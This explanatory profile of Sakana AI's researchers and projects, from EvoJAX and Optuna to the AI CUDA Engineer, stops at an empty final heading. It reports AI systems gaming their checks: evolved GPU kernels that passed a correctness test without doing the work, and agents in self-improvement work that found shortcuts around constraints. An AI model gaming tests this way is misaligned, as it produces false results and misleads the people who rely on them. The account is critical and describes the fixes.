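# Sakana AI's researchers: Takuya Akiba, Robert Tjarko Lange and their colleagues

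## Who were Sakana AI's first researchers, and where did they come from?

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI, an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo, in July 2023. The company's *About* page lists Ha as chief executive, Jones as chief technology officer and Ito as chairman. Ha had traded interest rates at Goldman Sachs and later led the Tokyo research team of Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. Jones co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. Ito had worked at Japan's foreign ministry, then at the online marketplace Mercari and the image-model developer Stability AI. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish. The founders wanted to borrow ideas from nature, particularly evolution and the way fish form a school by following simple rules.

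Much of the company's research starts from large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Other foundation models handle images, sound or several kinds of data together.

The other recurring tool, the evolutionary algorithm, is older. It starts with a set of candidate solutions, scores each one, discards the low-scoring ones, makes varied copies of the high-scoring ones, and repeats. It needs only the scores. Ordinary neural-network training uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) would change the error, and this works only if every step from weight to error is smooth.

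### The founding team

In January 2024 Sakana AI named nine people as its founding team and announced a $30 million seed round led by the American venture firm Lux Capital.

| Name | Earlier institutions, as announced | Latest confirmed role |
|---|---|---|
| David Ha | Google Brain, Goldman Sachs | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Llion Jones | Google Research | Co-founder and chief technology officer |
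| Ren Ito | Mercari, Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Co-founder and chairman; also head of the subsidiary Sakana Defense since November 2026 |
| Takuya Akiba | Preferred Networks, Stability AI | Chief Scientist (October 2026) |
| Yujin Tang | Google Brain, Google DeepMind | Research scientist (December 2025) |
| Robert Lange | Google DeepMind, TU Berlin | Staff Research Scientist (October 2026) |
| Tarin Clanuwat | Google Brain, Google DeepMind, National Institute of Informatics | Founding-team member (January 2024) |
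| Makoto Shing | Rinna, Stability AI | Founding-team member (January 2024) |
| Qi Sun | LAION, Tokyo Institute of Technology | Founding-team member (January 2024) |

Akiba's and Lange's titles come from a symposium report on Sakana AI's *Blog*.

Five of the nine had worked at Google. Ha, Tang and Clanuwat had all worked for it in Tokyo, and Lange had published with Tang in 2023 on benchmarks for evolving neural networks, so the core of the group knew each other's work before Sakana AI was founded.

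The second group came from firms that build AI in Japan. Akiba had worked at Preferred Networks, a Tokyo deep-learning company, and Shing at Rinna, a Tokyo company that grew out of a Microsoft chatbot project. Both then moved to Stability AI's Japanese arm. Ito's entry in the announcement doesn't mention Stability AI, but Sakana's current biography of him includes an executive post there, so three of the nine had worked at Stability AI. Sun, who fits neither group, had been at a university and at LAION, a non-profit that assembles open collections of images and captions.

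The two groups soon worked together. Akiba, Shing and Sun wrote the company's 2024 model-merging paper with Tang and Ha, from the Google group. The paper used evolution to combine existing models into new ones.

The people named on a Sakana AI paper may be employees, interns or outside co-authors. Interns work at the company for a few months, usually in the middle of a degree, and may put its name on the resulting paper. Outside co-authors work or study elsewhere throughout. Sakana AI's *Member of Technical Staff RSI Lab* advertisement lists full-time positions, one-year residencies and four-month internships, and several of the company's best-known projects were collaborations with universities, including Oxford, Cambridge, British Columbia and MIT.

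### Yujin Tang

Tang studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, then took a master's degree at Waseda University and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Tokyo. He went on to join Google Brain in Tokyo, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023. His stated interests are reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), robotics, evolutionary algorithms and generative models. In 2021 he and Ha wrote a survey of collective intelligence in deep learning, the theme that Sakana AI later represented in its logo.

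His best-documented contribution from the Google years is *EvoJAX* (Tang, Tian and Ha, 2022), a software toolkit for neuroevolution, which means training a neural network with an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate solution is a complete list of the network's weights. The method suits problems with no smooth error to follow, but in 2022 it was slow in practice because most of its users still ran it on clusters of ordinary processors (CPUs). The rest of machine learning had moved to accelerators, chips that carry out thousands of identical operations at once.

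In the conventional set-up, the algorithm hands each candidate to a separate process, and each process keeps its own copy of the network and of the task. On an accelerator those copies waste resources, and most deep-learning software copes badly with many processes at once. EvoJAX puts the algorithm, the network and the task into one program for the accelerator, using JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing. One round of training goes like this:

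1. The algorithm takes its current guess at the weights, μ, and adds random noise to it to make n candidates, θ₁ to θₙ.
2. The program starts the task for every candidate and stacks all these tasks into one large array.
3. A single network computes the actions of all the candidates together. It can do so because it treats the weights as data, just like the observations from the task.
4. The tasks advance by one step, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the tasks end. Each candidate θᵢ then has a score, fᵢ.
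5. The algorithm receives the scores, moves μ towards the better candidates, and the next round begins.

The first release came with an algorithm known as PGPE, which belongs to the family of evolution strategies. In the simplest version of this idea, with noise of size σ, the direction of the move in step 5 is

g = (1 / nσ²) · Σ fᵢ (θᵢ − μ).

Each candidate pulls μ towards itself in proportion to its score. The formula doesn't use the task's derivative, so the task can include yes-or-no choices, collisions or anything else that is hard to differentiate. Because g takes the place of the gradient used in ordinary training, the toolkit can reuse optimizers developed for deep learning.

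The cleanest comparison comes from a classic control problem, in which a cart must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. In the hard version, where starting positions vary greatly, the older code took 37 minutes on 96 CPUs to reach a widely accepted score, while EvoJAX took 2 minutes on one graphics processor. The time to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits fell from 36 minutes to 3. The largest speedup, from 201 minutes to 9 for a simulated four-legged walker, is harder to interpret because the two runs used different physics simulators, which may account for some of the gain.

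All of these compare whole set-ups, including hardware, so they don't show that evolution needed fewer trials. Tang and colleagues also say that in practice anyone would use ordinary training for handwritten digits, and that a task that can't run in parallel gains little because communication between processes becomes the bottleneck. With the toolkit, though, a researcher could now try an idea in minutes. The second author, Yingtao Tian, later joined Sakana AI as well, so all three authors ended up at the company.

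At Sakana AI Tang turned the same interests on foundation models. Four papers, which appeared at conferences in 2025, show the range.

Transformer² adapts an LLM to a new task while it runs. Any matrix of weights W can be split into three parts, W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, which set the strength of each component of the matrix. Transformer² leaves U and V unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a short "expert" vector for each skill that raises or lowers these strengths. The model then processes each request twice, first to identify the kind of task and then to answer with suitable vectors applied. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an expert vector has 4,096 numbers, while LoRA, the usual lightweight method of adapting a model, needs 131,072 at a typical setting (rank 16). Tang reports that Transformer² nevertheless outperforms LoRA.

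The evolved memory models, or NAMMs, deal with long inputs. A Transformer stores information about every earlier piece of text, so its memory use grows with the text. A NAMM is a small add-on network that selects what to keep using only the Transformer's attention values, which record how heavily each piece of text draws on the others. Keeping or dropping something is a yes-or-no choice that provides no gradient for training, so the researchers evolved the network instead, which links the work directly to EvoJAX. According to Tang's summary, it improved results on long texts while sharply cutting the stored input. It also worked without retraining on models for vision and control, presumably because attention values look much the same whatever the data.

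CycleQD breeds a population of LLMs with different skills. It builds on "quality diversity", a kind of evolutionary search that keeps the best candidate of each type. Scores on one task measure quality while scores on the others define the types, and the tasks take turns as the quality measure. CycleQD creates new models by merging two parents and slightly changing the singular values of their weights. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, it beat conventional fine-tuning on coding, operating-system and database tasks and matched GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result was interesting because such a small model achieved it, though it was not a record, since OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

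ASAL has the least to do with LLMs. Researchers in artificial life build simple simulated worlds, such as Conway's Game of Life, and look for rules that produce lifelike behavior. They usually judge the results by eye, but ASAL uses a model that processes both images and text. It can search for a world that matches a written description, one that keeps producing new things, or a set of worlds that differ as much as possible from each other. One of the earlier EvoJAX demonstrations used a similar method, evolving arrangements of triangles until an image-and-text model rated them a good match for a phrase.

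Tang is listed last of four authors on both the NAMM and CycleQD papers, the position usually given to the senior researcher. Transformer² has three authors, including Tang. ASAL has seven, several of them from outside the company, and its first author, Akarsh Kumar, was a doctoral student at MIT.

Tang's website described him as a research scientist at Sakana AI in December 2025. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still listed the company among his organizations in June 2026. This is only weak evidence that he still worked there, since such a listing can easily remain after someone leaves.

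### Tarin Clanuwat, Makoto Shing and Qi Sun

Clanuwat came to AI from classical Japanese literature, and is best known for software that reads *kuzushiji*, the cursive script of old Japanese books, which few people today can read. Ha co-authored Clanuwat's 2018 dataset of these characters, well before either was at Sakana AI. At the company, Clanuwat worked on Evo-Ukiyoe, a 2024 model that generates images in the style of Japanese woodblock prints.

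Shing built Japanese versions of generative models, including Japanese Stable Diffusion at Rinna in 2022. Besides working on the model-merging paper, Shing was first author of TAID (2025), a method of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. TAID gradually moves the target from the small model's own output towards the large model's, so that the small model is never too far from its target to learn from it.

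Sun is first author of Transformer² and a co-author of the NAMM and model-merging papers. Transformer² lists his affiliations as Sakana AI and Institute of Science Tokyo (the successor of the Tokyo Institute of Technology), so he can't be classed simply as an employee or a student.

### Later arrivals and the research groups

The company has since divided much of its research among named groups. The most prominent is the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, or RSI Lab, which opened in June 2026. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes its task as "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI". The lab plans to build models suited to acting on their own and use them to power The AI Scientist, the company's automated research system, which would then help build better models. Sakana AI acknowledges that in earlier attempts, some systems changed themselves in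 ways that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and some agents found shortcuts around their constraints. The lab has three teams, for language models (under Akiba), world models and self-improvement research (where Lange works).

Sebastian Risi and Stefania Druga represented the world-model work at the company's symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, so a machine can try out an action before taking it. Risi earned his doctorate at the University of Central Florida in 2012, held a fellowship at Cornell and works on neuroevolution and evolutionary robotics, a background similar to Tang's and Ha's. Druga earlier created Cognimates, a platform for teaching children about AI.

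Risi argued that robots are still too slow and unreliable for the home. Even when they complete a task, he said, 18 to 28% of the time they have not done it as instructed. He proposed having a small, fast model suggest plans and a world model reject most of them, so that only a few are tried on a real robot. The results would then be used to improve the first model. Druga described an early test in which a simulated robot arm, at first unable to open a drawer or put an object away, learned to do both after its controller repeatedly received recordings of its failures. The approach had not yet been tested on a physical arm.

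Sakana AI presented both as RSI Lab researchers without giving more exact titles, and their joining dates are unconfirmed. The IT University of Copenhagen's *Personlig profil* of Risi lists him as a professor there, so he may well hold two posts.

Jürgen Schmidhuber is one of the inventors of the LSTM, a network design that dominated language processing before the Transformer. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced on 24 September that he was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor "alongside his current positions". He is therefore not a full-time member of staff, but he visits Tokyo regularly and helps to guide the RSI Lab. He and Ha were in contact years before the company was founded. Ha heard him speak at a workshop in 2016, built a world model that learned to drive a simulated racing car, and emailed him the results. Their joint paper, "World Models", followed in 2018. At the symposium,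 Schmidhuber stressed that Ha had led the work.

The Frontier Intelligence Group looks for what might replace present methods, while the RSI Lab hopes those methods can be made to improve themselves. Sakana AI (2026) announced the group on 18 September but described it as a collective that had already been growing inside the company, with regular meetings, outside speakers and time for speculative work. Jones has argued for it publicly, saying that the Transformer's success has crowded out the kind of freedom that produced it. Its members' projects include the Continuous Thought Machine, whose artificial neurons carry information in the timing of their activity. Another project trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the standard method, which the group thinks a real brain could not use.

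Two more groups followed in November 2026. Ha and Akihiro Umegai, the company's Chief of Security Research, lead the Security Research Group, which studies cyber defense and the safety of AI systems. The company keeps this group separate from its commercial business. The Applied Research Lab opened four days later with a program in finance and economics. For now it takes people only as interns or visiting researchers, so people who are not permanent staff may well help write its first papers.

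## What did Takuya Akiba bring, and what has he done at Sakana AI?

Takuya Akiba, who leads the RSI Lab's language-model team, was already well known for his software when he joined Sakana AI. He had created Optuna, a tool that searches for good training settings, and ChainerMN, which spreads the training of one neural network over many chips.

### From programming contests to deep learning

Akiba earned a bachelor's degree in 2011, a master's in 2013 and a doctorate in computer science in 2015, all at the University of Tokyo. He was also one of the world's strongest competitive programmers, who race to write programs that solve set problems. He came fourth in the TopCoder Open final of 2012, and in April 2013 his TopCoder rating was the fourth highest in the world.

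In an interview for the University of Tokyo's *Putting skills to the test in the midst of changing technology* (2024), Akiba recalled losing a high-school contest to a student whose code was messy but whose algorithm was better. The loss turned his attention from writing good code to finding good algorithms.

At graduate school he worked on fast algorithms for large real-world networks, such as the connections on social media. A typical problem is to find how many steps separate two people, s and t. Searching outwards from one of them is slow when the network has millions of members. Pruned landmark labeling, which Akiba developed with Yoichi Iwata and Yuichi Yoshida, does most of the work in advance. It stores a short list for each person, giving the distances to certain landmarks w, and then calculates

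d(s, t) = min [d(s, w) + d(w, t)],

where w runs over the landmarks that appear on both lists. The lists stay short because the program, while building them, stops searching beyond any person whose distance it can already work out from the existing lists. ML Anthology's *Akiba, Takuya*, a list of publications, includes a 2015 extension that finds the lengths of several shortest paths instead of one.

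After his doctorate, Akiba became an assistant professor at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. About a year later he joined Preferred Networks and switched to deep learning, because he thought the important problems in his old field were gradually being solved. He learned the subject from scratch, partly by reading source code. Stability AI (2023) announced that he had joined its Japanese arm on 1 June 2023 as a senior research scientist. Sakana AI included him in its founding team in January 2024, but the exact month of his move is unconfirmed.

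According to the University of Tokyo interview, Akiba had no experience with LLMs when he joined Sakana AI. This is hard to reconcile with his months at Stability AI, which was developing LLMs, so the remark may describe his move into generative AI as a whole.

### Optuna

At Preferred Networks, Akiba proposed Optuna, software that automates the search for a model's hyperparameters. These are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Testing one set can take hours. Akiba wrote the first version of Optuna and built up the team behind it, and the company released it as open-source software in December 2018.

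A search works as follows:

1. The user writes an ordinary function that trains a model and returns its error. Whenever the function needs a hyperparameter, it asks Optuna for a value within a given range.
2. Optuna runs the function once, which counts as one trial, and records the values and the resulting error.
3. It uses the record to choose values for the next trial, and repeats.

Optuna's website shows this with a toy problem, finding the x between −10 and 10 that minimizes (x − 2)². After 100 trials, the best x in the example is about 2.002, close to the true answer of 2.

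Earlier tools usually required users to list every hyperparameter before the search began. Optuna builds the list while the function runs, an approach known as "define-by-run". If Optuna picks three layers for one trial, an ordinary loop in the function can then get a width for each of them. If it picks five for the next trial, the same loop gets five widths, so the user never has to define widths for layers that may not exist.

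By default, Optuna chooses hyperparameter values with the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which James Bergstra and colleagues published in 2011. The first few trials use random values. After that, TPE sorts the finished trials by result and splits them into a small good group (the best tenth, say) and the rest. For each hyperparameter, it builds a smooth curve for each group by placing a small bump at every value tried in that group. The curve l(x) shows which values are common among the good trials, and g(x) shows which are common among the rest. TPE then draws candidates from l(x) and chooses the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).

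Suppose a learning rate of 0.001 has l = 0.8 and g = 0.2, while 0.003 has l = 0.9 and g = 0.6. The l/g ratios are 4 and 1.5, so TPE chooses 0.001, even though 0.003 is slightly more common among the good trials. The search has tried values near 0.003 more often, and many of those trials went badly.

Optuna also saves time by pruning, or stopping weak trials early. One simple rule stops a trial if its best result so far is worse than the median of earlier trials at the same stage. Suppose a full trial lasts ten epochs (passes through the training data), and after three epochs the errors of five earlier trials were 20, 24, 27, 31 and 38%, with a median of 27%. A new trial whose best error so far is 33% stops there and saves seven epochs, while one at 25% continues. If half of the next 20 trials stop at this point, all 20 together take 10 × 10 + 10 × 3 = 130 epochs instead of 200.

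Stopping trials early can discard one that improves slowly but would have ended with the lowest error. For example, a trial with 29% error after three epochs would stop no matter how much it would have improved later. Users can reduce this risk by making every trial run for a minimum number of epochs, but this saves less computation.

Preferred Networks still leads Optuna's development, with many outside contributors. The package listing for *optuna 5.1.0* (Akiba, 2026), released on 16 November, names Akiba as author. This credits him with creating Optuna and doesn't show that he maintains it.

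Optuna 5.0 came out on 7 September. Preferred Networks (2026) reported in *PFN Releases Fast, Memory-Efficient Rust Implementation of Optuna as “Rustuna”* that Optuna 5.0 improves TPE and makes a version of it the default for problems with several goals, such as accuracy and speed. The new version can also estimate which hyperparameters matter most when the set of hyperparameters changes from trial to trial, as define-by-run allows. Optuna's monthly downloads have passed 18.3 million, more than six times the figure when version 4.0 came out.

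Rustuna, released the same day, is a rewrite of Optuna in Rust, a faster programming language. Preferred Networks found it up to 1,000 times faster in some uses, and it used about half the memory in their test with 100,000 trials. The speedup applies to Optuna's own calculations, not to the user's function, so it should matter most in searches with huge numbers of quick trials and very little when each trial trains a large network for hours.

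### ChainerMN and the 15-minute record

ChainerMN added distributed training to Chainer, Preferred Networks' deep-learning library. When Akiba began work on ChainerMN in 2016, many researchers favored asynchronous training, in which each chip updates the shared weights as soon as it finishes its share of the work. No chip has to wait, but some updates are based on outdated weights. Akiba gave priority to synchronous training, in which each chip processes its own examples, then all the chips average their results and apply the same update before continuing. Synchronous training later became the usual method.

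In 2017 his team used ChainerMN to train ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in 15 minutes on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), then the fastest time in the world. Facebook's researchers had taken an hour with 256 GPUs. Using four times as many GPUs thus made training about four times as fast, although the resulting model was slightly less accurate (74.9% against about 76%).

The hard part was keeping the network accurate with few weight updates. Each of the 1,024 GPUs processed 32 images at a time, so the weights changed only once for every 32,768 images. Over 90 passes through the 1.28 million training images, that made only about 3,500 updates, so each had to be large. Large updates at the start can ruin training, so the team began with a more cautious update rule and moved gradually to the standard one. The team also had to deal with hardware failures and debug other companies'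 software.

Other groups beat the record in 2018, and Preferred Networks stopped developing Chainer in 2019 and switched to PyTorch. Akiba's experience is still relevant to his current job, which again involves training a model from scratch on many chips.

### Evolutionary Model Merge

Akiba's first work at Sakana AI was on making new models by merging existing ones, without training. He is first author of the company's 2024 paper on this, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. Hobbyists were already combining open models, mostly by intuition and trial and error. The paper used an evolutionary algorithm to choose how to combine them, and merged models in two ways.

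One way combines the weights. It works when the source models all descend from the same base model, so that their weights correspond one to one. If θ₀ holds the base model's weights and θᵢ those of source model i, the difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ represents what the later training added. In simplified form, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ wᵢτᵢ.

The method also drops part of each difference and resolves conflicts where two models would change the same weight in opposite directions. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the mixing strengths wᵢ and the share of each difference to keep, with separate values for different layers.

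The other way keeps the weights fixed and changes the path through the layers. Text might pass through some layers of one model, then some of another, and perhaps through the same layers again. The number of possible paths is enormous, so the researchers put all the layers in a fixed order, repeated the sequence a few times, and gave each position an on-off switch. For two models with 32 layers each, three repetitions require 192 switches. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good switch settings and for numbers that rescale the signal when it passes between layers that weren't consecutive in the original models.

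Both searches used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adjusts how widely, and in which directions, it spreads its next candidates. The researchers ran it through Optuna for the weights and EvoJAX for the paths, tools that Akiba and Tang, respectively, had built at earlier employers.

The main experiment combined a Japanese model with two English models trained for mathematics. An evolutionary algorithm chose recipes for combining the models based on scores on 1,069 translated word problems. The researchers tested the resulting models on 250 other problems and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

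| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B (mathematics) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B (mathematics) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both | 55.2 | 66.2 |

Most of the improvement came from merging the weights, which raised the mathematics score 22 points above the best source model. The general score rose too, so the model's Japanese didn't get worse. Adding the path search raised the mathematics score another 3.2 points, but that is only eight of the 250 questions and could be chance, and the general score fell. The result suggests that the source models already had the two skills between them and that merging combined those skills in one model. It doesn't show that merging can produce a skill that none of the source models has. The method also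 depends on other people training and releasing good models.

### Distillation and search at answer time

Akiba's later papers mostly list him last, in the senior position. ML Anthology lists him last of five authors on TAID, the distillation method that Shing led, and last of six on AB-MCTS, a method of searching for answers.

During training, TAID moves the small model's target towards the large model's output. The small model can't follow if the target moves too quickly, but moving it too slowly wastes training time. TAID therefore adjusts the pace to the small model's progress, speeding up when its error is falling quickly. The researchers used this method to build a model for images and text with 2 billion weights that outperformed others with up to 4 billion.

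AB-MCTS, short for adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search, uses more computing power after a user has asked a question. This can mean prompting an LLM for many independent answers or prompting it to improve one answer repeatedly, and AB-MCTS chooses between the two at each step. It needs a way to score answers, such as running a proposed program on known examples. For each option, whether a new answer or an improvement to an existing one, it keeps a probability distribution over the score that option might produce. It draws one random number from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. If three attempts score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, it will mostly improve the third, but will sometimes start afresh in case a new answer leads to a higher score.

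An extended version also chooses which LLM to call. In 2025 the researchers tried it on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, with up to 250 calls per puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 23% through repeated independent attempts, AB-MCTS with the same model solved 27.5%, and AB-MCTS with three different models solved just over 30%. These figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, so they overstate how well the method would work in practice, where a user also needs to know which attempt to trust. According to AI Engineer's *Sakana AI*, the company uses AB-MCTS to run Sakana Marlin, a commercial product for business research.

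Akiba returned to programming contests with ALE-Agent, a system that writes algorithms for problems such as scheduling and routing, which have too many possible solutions to check them all. Sakana AI entered it in live contests against human experts, and after a few attempts it finished first.

### Ingenuity, scaling and Sakana Sawara

All this work at Sakana AI fits the preference Akiba expressed in his 2024 interview with the University of Tokyo. He accepted that LLMs improve reliably as developers add data, but the approach didn't appeal to him. "There is no special creativity; everyone is doing pretty much the same thing," he said. He wanted to compete on ingenuity instead, and shared the company's aim of taking a completely different approach.

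On 26 October 2026, Akiba, as chief scientist, announced that Sakana AI would pre-train its own language models from scratch. The series is provisionally named Sakana Sawara. His team planned to begin pre-training a small model, Sawara Small, in December and to release its weights in spring 2027 if all goes well, with a larger model to follow. On 2 December, Sakana AI still described Sawara only as "upcoming".

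Sakana AI made its earlier model, Namazu, by post-training an open model, which means giving an already trained model further training, in this case for Japanese users. Akiba's reasons for now going further are partly practical. He said that data, software and training recipes had become easier to obtain, so building a model now costs less. A company can also train a model on its own tools and tasks, and such a specialized model sometimes beats a general one. Sawara is meant to work as an agent from the start, including on coding and long tasks that require tools.

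He also wants the control that comes with building a model from scratch. The model can support the company's products, and because the researchers will know exactly how they trained it, they can study self-improvement more broadly. Sawara might then help develop its own next version, a process Akiba called "fractional RSI" because people and other models would still do much of the work.

Akiba argues that Sakana AI can compete with companies that have far more chips because developing LLMs is mainly a research competition. He cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing. Much of the rest went to experiments. He argued that progress is computing power multiplied by research efficiency, meaning how much a team learns from each experiment. He therefore prefers a small team of very able people who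 use AI heavily.

The two positions are partly consistent. Akiba still wants to win by ingenuity, which he now applies to choosing experiments. But he has changed his mind about where to compete. In 2024 he wanted to avoid the standard path, which is to pre-train a language model. His team's recruitment notice on Sakana AI's website lists among its tasks estimating scaling laws, the rules that relate a model's performance to its size and data.

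Under his formula, progress is computing power times efficiency, so a team with a tenth of a rival's computing power still has to learn ten times as much from each unit of it to keep up. If anything, the Epoch AI estimate implies that keeping up is harder than that, because larger companies can also run far more experiments. Ha acknowledged a commercial risk as well at the same event, when he called foundation models some of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history.

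Sakana AI's own tests suggest why a Japanese model might be worth building and why a small one may struggle. In November the company tested 12 LLMs on 321 questions from Japan's 2026 financial qualification exams. The best open model scored 83.4, and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.8. Most models failed chiefly because they lacked information about Japanese rules, and rarely because of arithmetic. Training on more Japanese material could help. But among the nine open models, scores correlated strongly with the number of weights (0.82), probably because larger models can store more facts. Letting the models look things up cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12.4 points to 4.4, so Sawara Small's ability to use tools may matter more than the facts stored in its weights.

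## What did Robert Lange bring, and what has he built at Sakana AI?

Robert Tjarko Lange researches self-improvement in the RSI Lab. Before joining Sakana AI, he used evolution to find better rules for learning, and at the company he has combined it with LLMs to find better programs.

### From economics to meta-learning

Lange took a first degree in economics at the University of Cologne, then master's degrees in data science at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and in computing at Imperial College London. He became a doctoral researcher at Science of Intelligence (SCIoI), a Berlin research cluster, in October 2019, according to SCIoI's page *Robert Lange*. Henning Sprekeler supervised him at TU Berlin. Lange described his subject as meta-reinforcement learning on an older homepage, and later called it evolutionary meta-learning. Meta-learning means searching for a learning method that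 does well on many tasks.

Some of his Berlin work was close to biology. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2022), Lange and Sprekeler found that whether an animal should learn a behavior or be born with it depends on how uncertain the environment is, how complex the task is and how long the animal lives. Shortly before joining Sakana AI, Lange was also second author of a 2023 study of wild fish that dive in waves, many thousands at a time, when predators threaten them. The best-fitting model suggested that the shoal is in a state in which information about an attack spreads most effectively.

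During his doctorate, Lange interned with DeepMind's Discovery team and then worked as a full-time student researcher with Google DeepMind in Tokyo, before he joined Sakana AI's founding team. Whether he has completed the doctorate is unconfirmed. After a programming contest in 2025, a biography for a talk at Yale FDS, Yale University's data-science institute, still described him as a final-year PhD student. SCIoI now lists him among its alumni but doesn't mention a degree.

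Two of Lange's influences, Ha and Schmidhuber, are now his colleagues. In Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), Lange said that Ha's research had shaped his doctorate, particularly the work on hypernetworks, networks that produce the weights of other networks. At Sakana AI's October 2026 symposium, he also cited Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, on genetic algorithms that repeatedly refine themselves, as an influence.

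### evosax and gymnax

In 2022, Lange released evosax, a collection of evolution strategies written in JAX. Unlike EvoJAX, it focuses on the algorithms and gives them all the same interface, so a researcher can swap one for another without rewriting the experiment. Each round follows the same pattern as in EvoJAX. The strategy produces candidates (ask), the user's code scores them (evaluate), and the strategy uses the scores to update how it generates the next ones (tell).

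The simplest update is μ′ = μ + αg, where α is the step size and g is the direction defined earlier for EvoJAX (the sum of each candidate's score times its offset from μ, divided by nσ²).

Suppose the task is to find the x that maximizes −(x − 3)², which is 3. The current guess μ is 0, the noise size σ is 1, and the two candidates are 1 and −1. Their scores are −4 and −16. The sum is (−4)(1) + (−16)(−1) = 12, and dividing by nσ² = 2 gives g = 6. With α = 0.1, the new guess is 0.6, and the score at the guess rises from −9 to −5.76.

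Calculus also gives a slope of 6 at x = 0, but the strategy calculated it from the scores alone. The two match exactly because the candidates were conveniently chosen. Random candidates give only a rough estimate, so real searches use many at once.

JAX can take a function written for one candidate and apply it to a whole batch on a single chip. evosax lets researchers batch the search strategy in the same way, because its functions keep no hidden state. Each function takes the current guess, the noise size and the state of the random-number generator as inputs and returns them as outputs. A researcher can therefore run a hundred complete searches in parallel, each with a different step size, as easily as one search with a hundred candidates.

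gymnax does the same for the tasks. It provides JAX versions of standard reinforcement-learning problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, so that thousands of copies can run on the same chip as the program that is learning to solve them.

### Learned evolution strategies

Lange needed to run many searches at once to improve the update rule itself. People had designed the existing rules by hand. In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2022), written with researchers from DeepMind, he replaced part of the rule with a small neural network and used an evolutionary search to choose the network's weights.

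In simplified form, the rule is

μ′ = μ + α Σ wᵢ (θᵢ − μ),

where wᵢ is the influence of candidate i. In the basic strategy this influence is simply proportional to the score. In the learned one, the network works it out by comparing the candidates, using information such as their ranks and whether each has beaten the best score so far. It uses attention, the mechanism at the heart of the Transformer, so it can handle any number of candidates.

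The training has one evolutionary search inside another. An outer algorithm generates many versions of the network, each a different update rule. Each rule then runs its own search on a set of small test problems. The outer algorithm scores the rules by how good their solutions are and moves towards the better rules.

A rule trained on a few simple mathematical functions also worked on unfamiliar problems, and it outperformed established strategies at training neural networks for some image and control tasks. The researchers worked out roughly what the network did and wrote it as an explicit formula, which remained competitive. They also used the learned rule as the outer algorithm, so it took part in its own training. This is a small case of self-improvement within narrow limits, since people had fixed the general form of the update and chosen the test problems.

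Lange began using LLMs in this work in Tokyo. In *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (2024), Lange, Yingtao Tian and Yujin Tang showed an LLM a list of earlier candidates, sorted from worst to best, and asked it to propose a better one. Without special training for this, the LLM beat simple methods such as random search on test functions and small neural networks. It only chose numbers, but in Lange's work at Sakana AI, including the papers he co-wrote on DiscoPOP, The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, LLMs write code.

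### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an early attempt to evolve code this way. Its first results were partly false. Lange was first author of the paper. The system used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Writing good kernels takes expertise, and a faster one saves computing time whenever a model uses it.

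An LLM first translated an operation from PyTorch, the standard deep-learning library, into CUDA. An evolutionary algorithm then looked for faster versions. A test program compared each version's output with PyTorch's and measured its running time. Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's.

The company had also published the kernels, and outside programmers soon tried them. One reported that a kernel announced as much faster than the standard version was about three times slower. The error came from a loophole in the test program that let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the work. Sakana AI acknowledged within days that its system had found a way to "cheat". It apologized, credited the user who found the problem, and said it would strengthen the tests and revise the paper.

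Evolution makes a fault like this much worse. Suppose 99 correct kernels run up to 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch, while one that skips the work appears to run 100 times as fast. The algorithm keeps the false one and makes more like it, so one loophole can spread through the whole population. The most impressive results therefore need the most checking. Publishing the kernels at least let outsiders find the mistake quickly.

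Lange and his co-authors returned to the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which the publication list *Robert T. Lange* dates to September 2025. They argued that existing kernel tests had loopholes and covered too few conditions. They built a new set, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions and includes the backward calculations used in training. LLMs also inspect the code and filter out kernels that look wrong before they run on the GPU. The paper still reports kernels that outperform PyTorch in practical uses. More varied tests make cheating harder, but they can't rule out unknown loopholes.

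### ShinkaEvolve

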